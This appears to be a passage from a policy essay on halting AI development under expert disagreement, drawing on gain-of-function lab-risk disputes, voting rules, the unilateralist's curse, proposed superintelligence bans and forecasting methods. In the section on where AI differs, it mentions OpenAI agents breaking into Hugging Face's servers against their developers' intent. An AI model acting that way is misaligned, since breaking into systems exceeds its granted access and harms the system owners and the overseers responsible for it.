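Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, challenged nearly every row. By the usual statistical rule, the rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, so the data don't show that it is below 1 in 2,044. The 0.15% figure is close to the 0.2% they had used. They also thought Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. They estimated that treating a vaccinated worker would cut the spread of virus by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100.

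Their most important objection was that one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The people who then handled it had no reason to take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine.

If 1% of infections bypassed all of Fouchier's safeguards, his own infection rate for viruses would give an expected wait of about 1.2 million years instead of 33 billion. That may still be an acceptable risk for one laboratory, but it is nearly 30,000 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the 1%. As with the collider safety case, the chance that the argument fails matters much more than the risk if it holds.

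The estimates also differed partly because Fouchier described one unusually careful laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby started from an average one. A government setting rules for a whole field needs to know the risk from less careful laboratories too. Fouchier accepted part of this, since he wanted the research to restart only in laboratories with comparable precautions.

The factor that researchers could most easily check had the smallest effect. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compared 240 estimates and found that spread among ferrets explained 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in how they spread among people. Ferrets are therefore a fairly good guide, but even if Fouchier had dropped his adjustment for whether ferret results apply to people, his estimate would only have doubled.

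### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

The US government acted before either paper appeared. In October 2014, it stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), while vaccine development and disease surveillance continued.

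The government then commissioned a risk assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this kind of research in the US would cause a pandemic. We can roughly compare this range with the two papers' estimates. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories worldwide were doing such work on bird flu in 2017. If a quarter of them were in the US, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates imply a yearly US risk of 0.035% to 0.35%, which overlaps with Gryphon's range. Even Gryphon's lowest figure is almost 200,000 times the US risk that Fouchier's calculation implies if every laboratory were as careful as his.

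Gryphon's own range still covered a factor of 50, and the rules that followed didn't depend on where in that range the true risk fell. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* lists the principles for these reviews, including that the potential benefits had to justify the risks and that no safer method would work equally well. None of the principles set a maximum probability of a pandemic. Outsiders also couldn't easily see how reviewers weighed the risks. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* notes that the health department approved new experiments without telling the public, who learned of the approvals only in January 2019.

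In May 2025, President Trump ordered new restrictions. An NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was in place. An article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that 40 projects would stay suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

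The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, if serious harm to society could result. A single independent body must review borderline projects, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The suspensions continue until agencies have set up the reviews and issued detailed guidance, which was due by mid-November.

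Under this policy, reviewers mainly have to judge what an experiment might create, rather than how likely the result is to escape, which is the number Fouchier and his critics disagreed about. Airtight cabinets and quarantine therefore can't make a banned experiment acceptable. What an experiment might create is easier to judge, but the rule can stop safe work along with dangerous work. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter regulation, said the policy might turn out too loose or too strict. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

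Better accident data may eventually narrow the dispute. NIH (2026) proposed in August that the institutions it supports report every incident at the two highest containment levels, including possible exposures. The proposal would also extend its safety rules beyond genetically altered microbes to natural ones that cause disease in people. If laboratories also recorded hours worked, researchers could calculate an accident rate from far more than four infections.

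### What averaging or deferring would have meant

There is no sign that officials averaged the estimates in either case. For the Shuttle, the arithmetic mean of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, and the geometric pool is about 1 in 3,100. The actual loss rate was higher than both, though much closer to the mean. For the virus research, the mean of the two highest estimates is 0.05% per laboratory-year, while the geometric pool is about 1 in 6 million. Assuming a death toll of 17 million, the mean implies 8,400 expected deaths per laboratory-year and the geometric pool implies three. The choice of formula could therefore have decided the policy, and the Shuttle case alone isn't enough to determine which formula is better.

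NASA deferred to the people who ran the program. Feynman suspected that they either exaggerated its safety to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In 2014, the US government paused the work and paid outsiders to study the risk instead of deferring to Lipsitch or Fouchier. Lipsitch and Inglesby recommended something close to this, asking for assessors with no personal stake in the result. Fouchier declared that he had a stake, because he worked in the field and held a related patent.

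Each of these decisions was made without agreement on the risk. The researchers planned to pause for 60 days, but their pause lasted about four times that long. The 2014 pause lasted just over three years, and the suspensions of 2025 were still in force more than a year later. This is some reason to expect that a temporary halt to AI would last longer than planned. The pauses are weaker evidence for Bostrom's worry that a halt would become permanent, because the first two ended.

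### Where AI differs

Each Shuttle flight tested the risk estimates, and although a loss killed seven people, everyone else could learn from it. Nobody can test estimates of an AI catastrophe this way. The closest substitute is studying smaller failures, as NASA should have done with the eroded seals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, they did something their developers hadn't intended, and it would be a mistake to treat the limited damage as proof of a safety margin. But engineers knew how a burned-through seal could destroy a Shuttle, while A and D disagree about whether any similar chain of events could lead from an AI break-in to 800 million deaths.

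The virus dispute also shows that an argument that research is safe can weaken the case for continuing it. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments would then be a worse guide to which natural viruses threaten people, so stopping them would lose less. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is safe because it will never be very capable should also expect fewer benefits from it, and so expect to lose less from a halt. This doesn't apply to a sceptic who expects AI to be both powerful and easy to control.

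Halting AI would be a much bigger step than pausing the virus work. Researchers who lost funding for ferret experiments could study flu in other ways, and Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that only the benefit the riskier experiments offered beyond those alternatives should count as a loss. An AI halt would affect a large industry and its users. The US government could also stop most of the virus work by not funding it, though it acknowledges in its 2026 policy that stopping privately funded experiments would take new legislation. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so withholding grants would hardly slow it.

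## Who decides, who must agree and how estimates are distorted

Suppose five governments read the same panel's estimates and use the same 2% threshold. Four take the arithmetic mean, 12.2%, and want a halt. The fifth takes the median, 1%, and lets companies on its territory carry on. Work would continue there whatever formula the other four used. If any one government could instead stop the work everywhere, perhaps because it controlled the supply of AI chips, one government using the mean would be enough to cause a halt. In both cases, the outcome depends more on who has the power to stop the work than on how most of the governments average the estimates.

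### When any developer can go ahead

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. If they all want what is best for everyone but each judges the step alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. In 1859, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and released them.

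If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous AI system safe, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With five developers and a p of 10%, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. The example assumes that no developer is selfish or biased towards optimism.

The curse also applies when any one body can order a halt. If five bodies have this power, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, at least one will halt a safe system 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

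| Rule for five bodies, each wrong 10% of the time | Dangerous system goes ahead | Safe system halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can halt | 0.001% | 41% |

The majority vote has a lower expected loss than the single veto unless about half of all systems would certainly cause a catastrophe. This is true even though the losses assumed for the 2% threshold make letting such a system go ahead 49 times as bad as halting a safe one.

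That result depends on the errors being independent. If all five bodies rely on the same safety test, they will all be wrong whenever the test is misleading, and every rule in the table gives a 10% chance of each mistake. Shared errors weaken the curse but also remove the advantage of voting.

A developer who mistakenly holds back this year can still launch next year, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. If the five developers reassess a dangerous system each year, with new independent errors, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them launches it within three years.

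### Can developers correct for the curse themselves?

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers could reason similarly. A developer's decision to go ahead matters only if all the others have decided against it, and their reluctance is evidence that the developer is wrong. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should go ahead if the project seems to have any positive value. With four people, each should go ahead only if their estimate of the project's value is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates (one standard deviation).

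*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse mainly affects those who ignore their own fallibility, though people often talk as if it applied to everyone. This is right in theory, but to avoid the curse in practice, a company would have to know how many rivals had considered and rejected the same step, and then give up a product because of their opinion. Companies also have shareholders, so they don't fit the assumption that everyone wants only the common good.

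Another objection to the advice to conform comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues, who give this advice, concede that history doesn't clearly support it. They reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that societies may once have been so hostile to independent action that the curse partly offset this hostility. Acting without others' agreement has a further problem in the case of AI, because a failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it, as people could from the failures of past mavericks.

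The developer who goes ahead isn't always the most optimistic about AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build advanced AI, each of whom thinks its own system would be safer. The worse they expect a catastrophe to be, the more reason they have to win. Suppose E runs a company and thinks a rival's system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, but E's own has only a 40% chance. By E's estimate, winning would lower the expected loss by 10% of L, the loss from a catastrophe. For A, who puts the risk at 0.01%, the reduction could be at most 0.01% of L. E might therefore race harder than A, but also be the first to support a halt that bound both companies.

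### One veto, a majority or a consensus

If each panel member has a vote and applies the same threshold, the number of votes needed determines whose estimate counts.

| Votes needed for a halt | Votes needed to continue | Estimate that decides | Result at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | A (0.01%) | Continue |
| 4 | 2 | B (0.1%) | Continue |
| 3 | 3 | C (1%) | Continue |
| 2 | 4 | D (10%) | Halt |
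| 1 | 5 | E (50%) | Halt |

Requiring consensus can therefore have opposite effects. A government that requires it before halting lets A decide, and one that requires it before continuing lets E decide. If the rule allows one dissenter, B or D decides instead, and their estimates are still far from the panel's middle estimate.

The rule for ending a halt can differ from the rule for starting it, and a halt that takes a majority to start but a unanimous vote to end could easily outlast the reasons for it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5%, so C, D and E vote for a halt and win. New evidence then suggests that AI is safe, and all five agree on how strong it is. For a majority to lift the halt, the evidence must be about twice as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't, which brings C's estimate down to 0.5%. If lifting the halt takes four votes, the evidence must be 22 times as likely, and if it takes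 all five, about 200 times.

### The 2025 call for a ban

On October 22, 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. It asks for the ban to remain until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

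Requiring a broad scientific consensus on safety puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so the most pessimistic estimates have the most influence. How much influence they have depends on what "broad" means, who counts as a scientist and how small a risk counts as safe, none of which the Statement defines. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the risk of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. If safe means a risk below 2%, there was no majority among those researchers for the view that AI was safe, let alone a broad consensus.

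*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible version of such a ban. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. A coalition led by the US and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, which could let developers build more dangerous systems with the same computing power.

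Scher and colleagues' possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a research field with a record of solving such problems over several years. They think the halt might last decades. Since experts disagree about how hard the problem is, they argue that governments should prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the problem turned out to be easy. This makes sense if leaders can act on their own judgement, but is less reassuring if they have to wait for the same experts to agree.

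### What to ask an expert council

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used in training could end. Finke surveyed comparable treaties on subjects such as nuclear weapons, warships and the climate, and found none that specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

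One option is for a council of experts to forecast the risk of a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke writes that the agreement should end if the risk is substantially lower with it in place, but presumably means the reverse, since the agreement does the most good when it substantially lowers the risk.

A government that trusts the experts might still reject the council's answer because it cares about different dangers, such as mass unemployment rather than an AI system that escapes control, or because it is more or less cautious than the council. The council can estimate p in the threshold, but governments disagree about L and about how much harm the halt does. Finke expects countries to see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty, which would make them less likely to sign.

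The council could instead answer narrower questions chosen in advance, such as whether anyone has built a capable system with mathematically proven limits on what it can do, or whether skilled testers can still get harmful answers out of a system. A and D might agree that a system had passed such a test even if they disagreed about the risk by a factor of 1,000. But they would have to agree beforehand that the test was worth passing, and even a demanding test can miss weaknesses. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for 3,000 hours without anyone succeeding on all ten of its test cases. When the developers opened it to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

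Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories can't settle those conditions in time, they may agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. Countries could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

This reverses the default in the Statement, whose ban continues indefinitely if the experts never agree. Under Finke's proposal, the restrictions end unless the signatories agree to extend them. If an extension needs all of them, one optimistic government can end the restrictions for everybody. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of countries could decide instead, which would take this power away from the others. A fixed end date also gives developers a reason to stockpile chips and lobby against renewal as the date approaches.

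### Consensus may never come

Finke thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority, but he expects opinions to converge as the dangers become more apparent. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides in the 2022 tournament still disagreed after four months of discussion.

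A halt might make expert estimates converge even more slowly. If nobody builds more capable systems, experts can't find out whether such systems are controllable, and they keep their original opinions. Finke notes that a lack of accidents under the restrictions would be little evidence of what would happen without the restrictions.

Genetic research provides one encouraging precedent. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming them. The scientists could agree on precautions without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. They were also a fairly small group who could set the rules for their own laboratories. A consensus on AI would be easier to reach if it, too, were about which precautions were enough.

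### Exaggerating to get the decision you want

If a high estimate can trigger a halt, experts have a reason to overstate or understate the risk, depending on whether they want one. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers. These methods assume that people don't care how their answers are used, but Lehmann notes that policy advisers usually have political beliefs and may try to influence the decision.

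Suppose a halt would do harm equal to 10% of L and remove half the risk, so the threshold is 20%. The panel's arithmetic mean is 12.2%, so the government plans to continue. D thinks the government has greatly overestimated the harm of a halt, and reports a 90% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%. The mean rises to 28.2%, and the government orders a halt. The sceptics A, B and C can do little to offset this, because even if they all say zero, the mean falls by only about 0.2 percentage points.

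D's exaggeration would also raise the geometric pool from 1.0% to 2.4%, enough to cross a 2% threshold. Sceptics can distort this pool more than D can, since A can bring it down to zero by answering zero.

The median stays at 1% whether D says 10% or 90%. D could change it only by giving an estimate below C's, which would lower it. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied votes in which each person has a favourite option and likes other options less the further they are from it. He found that the risk of strategic voting is a reason to choose the median favourite. If each expert wants the official estimate to be as close as possible to their own, none of them can gain by lying. The same is true if the rule always picks another fixed rank, such as the second-highest estimate, so a government can be more cautious than the median without losing this protection.

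Using the median prevents lying only by experts who want the government to have the right number, and some will care more about whether it halts AI. Suppose C, whose estimate is the median, believes the risk is 1% but thinks the government's 2% threshold for a halt is too high. C can then get a halt by saying 3%.

Using the median also means ignoring how worried the most worried experts are. If D and E both had excellent evidence and honestly said 99%, the median would still be 1%. Officials can also manipulate the median by choosing who is on the panel. Adding two more experts who say 10% raises it from 1% to 10%, without anybody exaggerating.

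### Forecasts that nobody can reward

Forecasters usually have a reason to be honest because somebody later checks their answers. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives human extinction a probability of p loses p² if humanity survives and (1 − p)² if it doesn't, but nobody would be left to impose the second penalty. The forecaster therefore scores best by answering zero, whatever they believe. Lehmann gives the example of a consultant who estimates the chance that a company will go bankrupt and gets paid only if it doesn't.

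If expert E puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, the government orders a halt and no catastrophe follows, E can say that the halt worked. Nobody can see what would have happened without it, so the experts whose advice the government follows are the hardest to prove wrong.

Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to solve both problems. The organisers divide forecasters into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median answer. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

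Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea with 1,284 people who forecast ten things, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, almost four weeks ahead. They offered $100 prizes to the most accurate forecasters in one group, to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters in a second, and to people drawn at random in a third. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were nearly 0.2 standard deviations better than the third. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

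The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that the method works for forecasting extinction. The superforecasters in the experiment expected to be scored against real outcomes, whereas in a tournament about 2100, each team predicts the answers of another team that is also guessing what others will say.

### Does reciprocal scoring reward conformity?

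The simplest way to reward answers that nobody can check is to pay people for giving the same answer. Lehmann calls this a disguised guessing game. If you recognise an animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx but expect other people to write only "lynx", you are more likely to be paid if you write "lynx" too. Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea to groups. Lehmann expects a group's median to be a better guide to the truth than one person's answer, but it is unclear whether experts would still share knowledge that the other group probably lacks.

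Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure document, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will find it. But E and A mostly disagree about how to interpret evidence that both have seen, and a larger team doesn't help with that.

In their mathematical model, a forecaster wants to be close to both the truth and the average of the other forecasts, so the best answer is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. These two numbers are the same in the model because everyone expects the others' evidence to agree, on average, with their own. AI experts know that it doesn't, so for them the numbers differ. If E believes the probability of catastrophe is 50%, expects the others to say 3% and gives both aims equal weight, E should answer 26.5%. With the same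 expectation and weights, A, who believes 0.01%, should answer about 1.5%. Their estimates would then differ by a factor of 18 instead of 5,000, although neither has changed their mind. That would be especially unhelpful to a government that wants to use the whole range of estimates to decide.

The 2022 tournament reduced this danger by asking participants to give their own estimates and to predict other people's. Those who predicted best gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This may be because better judges see less danger. It may also be because people tend to assume that others think as they do, in which case those with common opinions will predict the group well without knowing more about the risk.

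Organisers can also try simply telling people that honest answers will earn them more. In an experiment Lehmann describes, people who didn't have to pay said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those who did have to pay gave 44%. Another group, who didn't have to pay but were told that a scoring system rewarded truthful answers, said 47%. AI experts would probably ask how the system worked, and nobody could promise them that an honest forecast about 2100 would earn the most.

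### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

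The expected share of the panel can differ a lot from the probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 15% to say so if it doesn't. They should then answer 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, which is more than twice the probability they believe. At least one superforecaster on the panel misread the question as asking for a probability, and others may have too, so we can't infer from the 23% how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

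The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about votes, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the votes and score the predictions. It also said the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. LEAP's questions about catastrophe asked for probabilities directly, so the same error doesn't affect those estimates.

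The institute could have asked the experts for both their own probability of rapid progress and their prediction of the vote. Only the prediction can earn a prize, which would give them a reason to think carefully. But a government deciding on a halt needs their own probability, because it would show what they believe.
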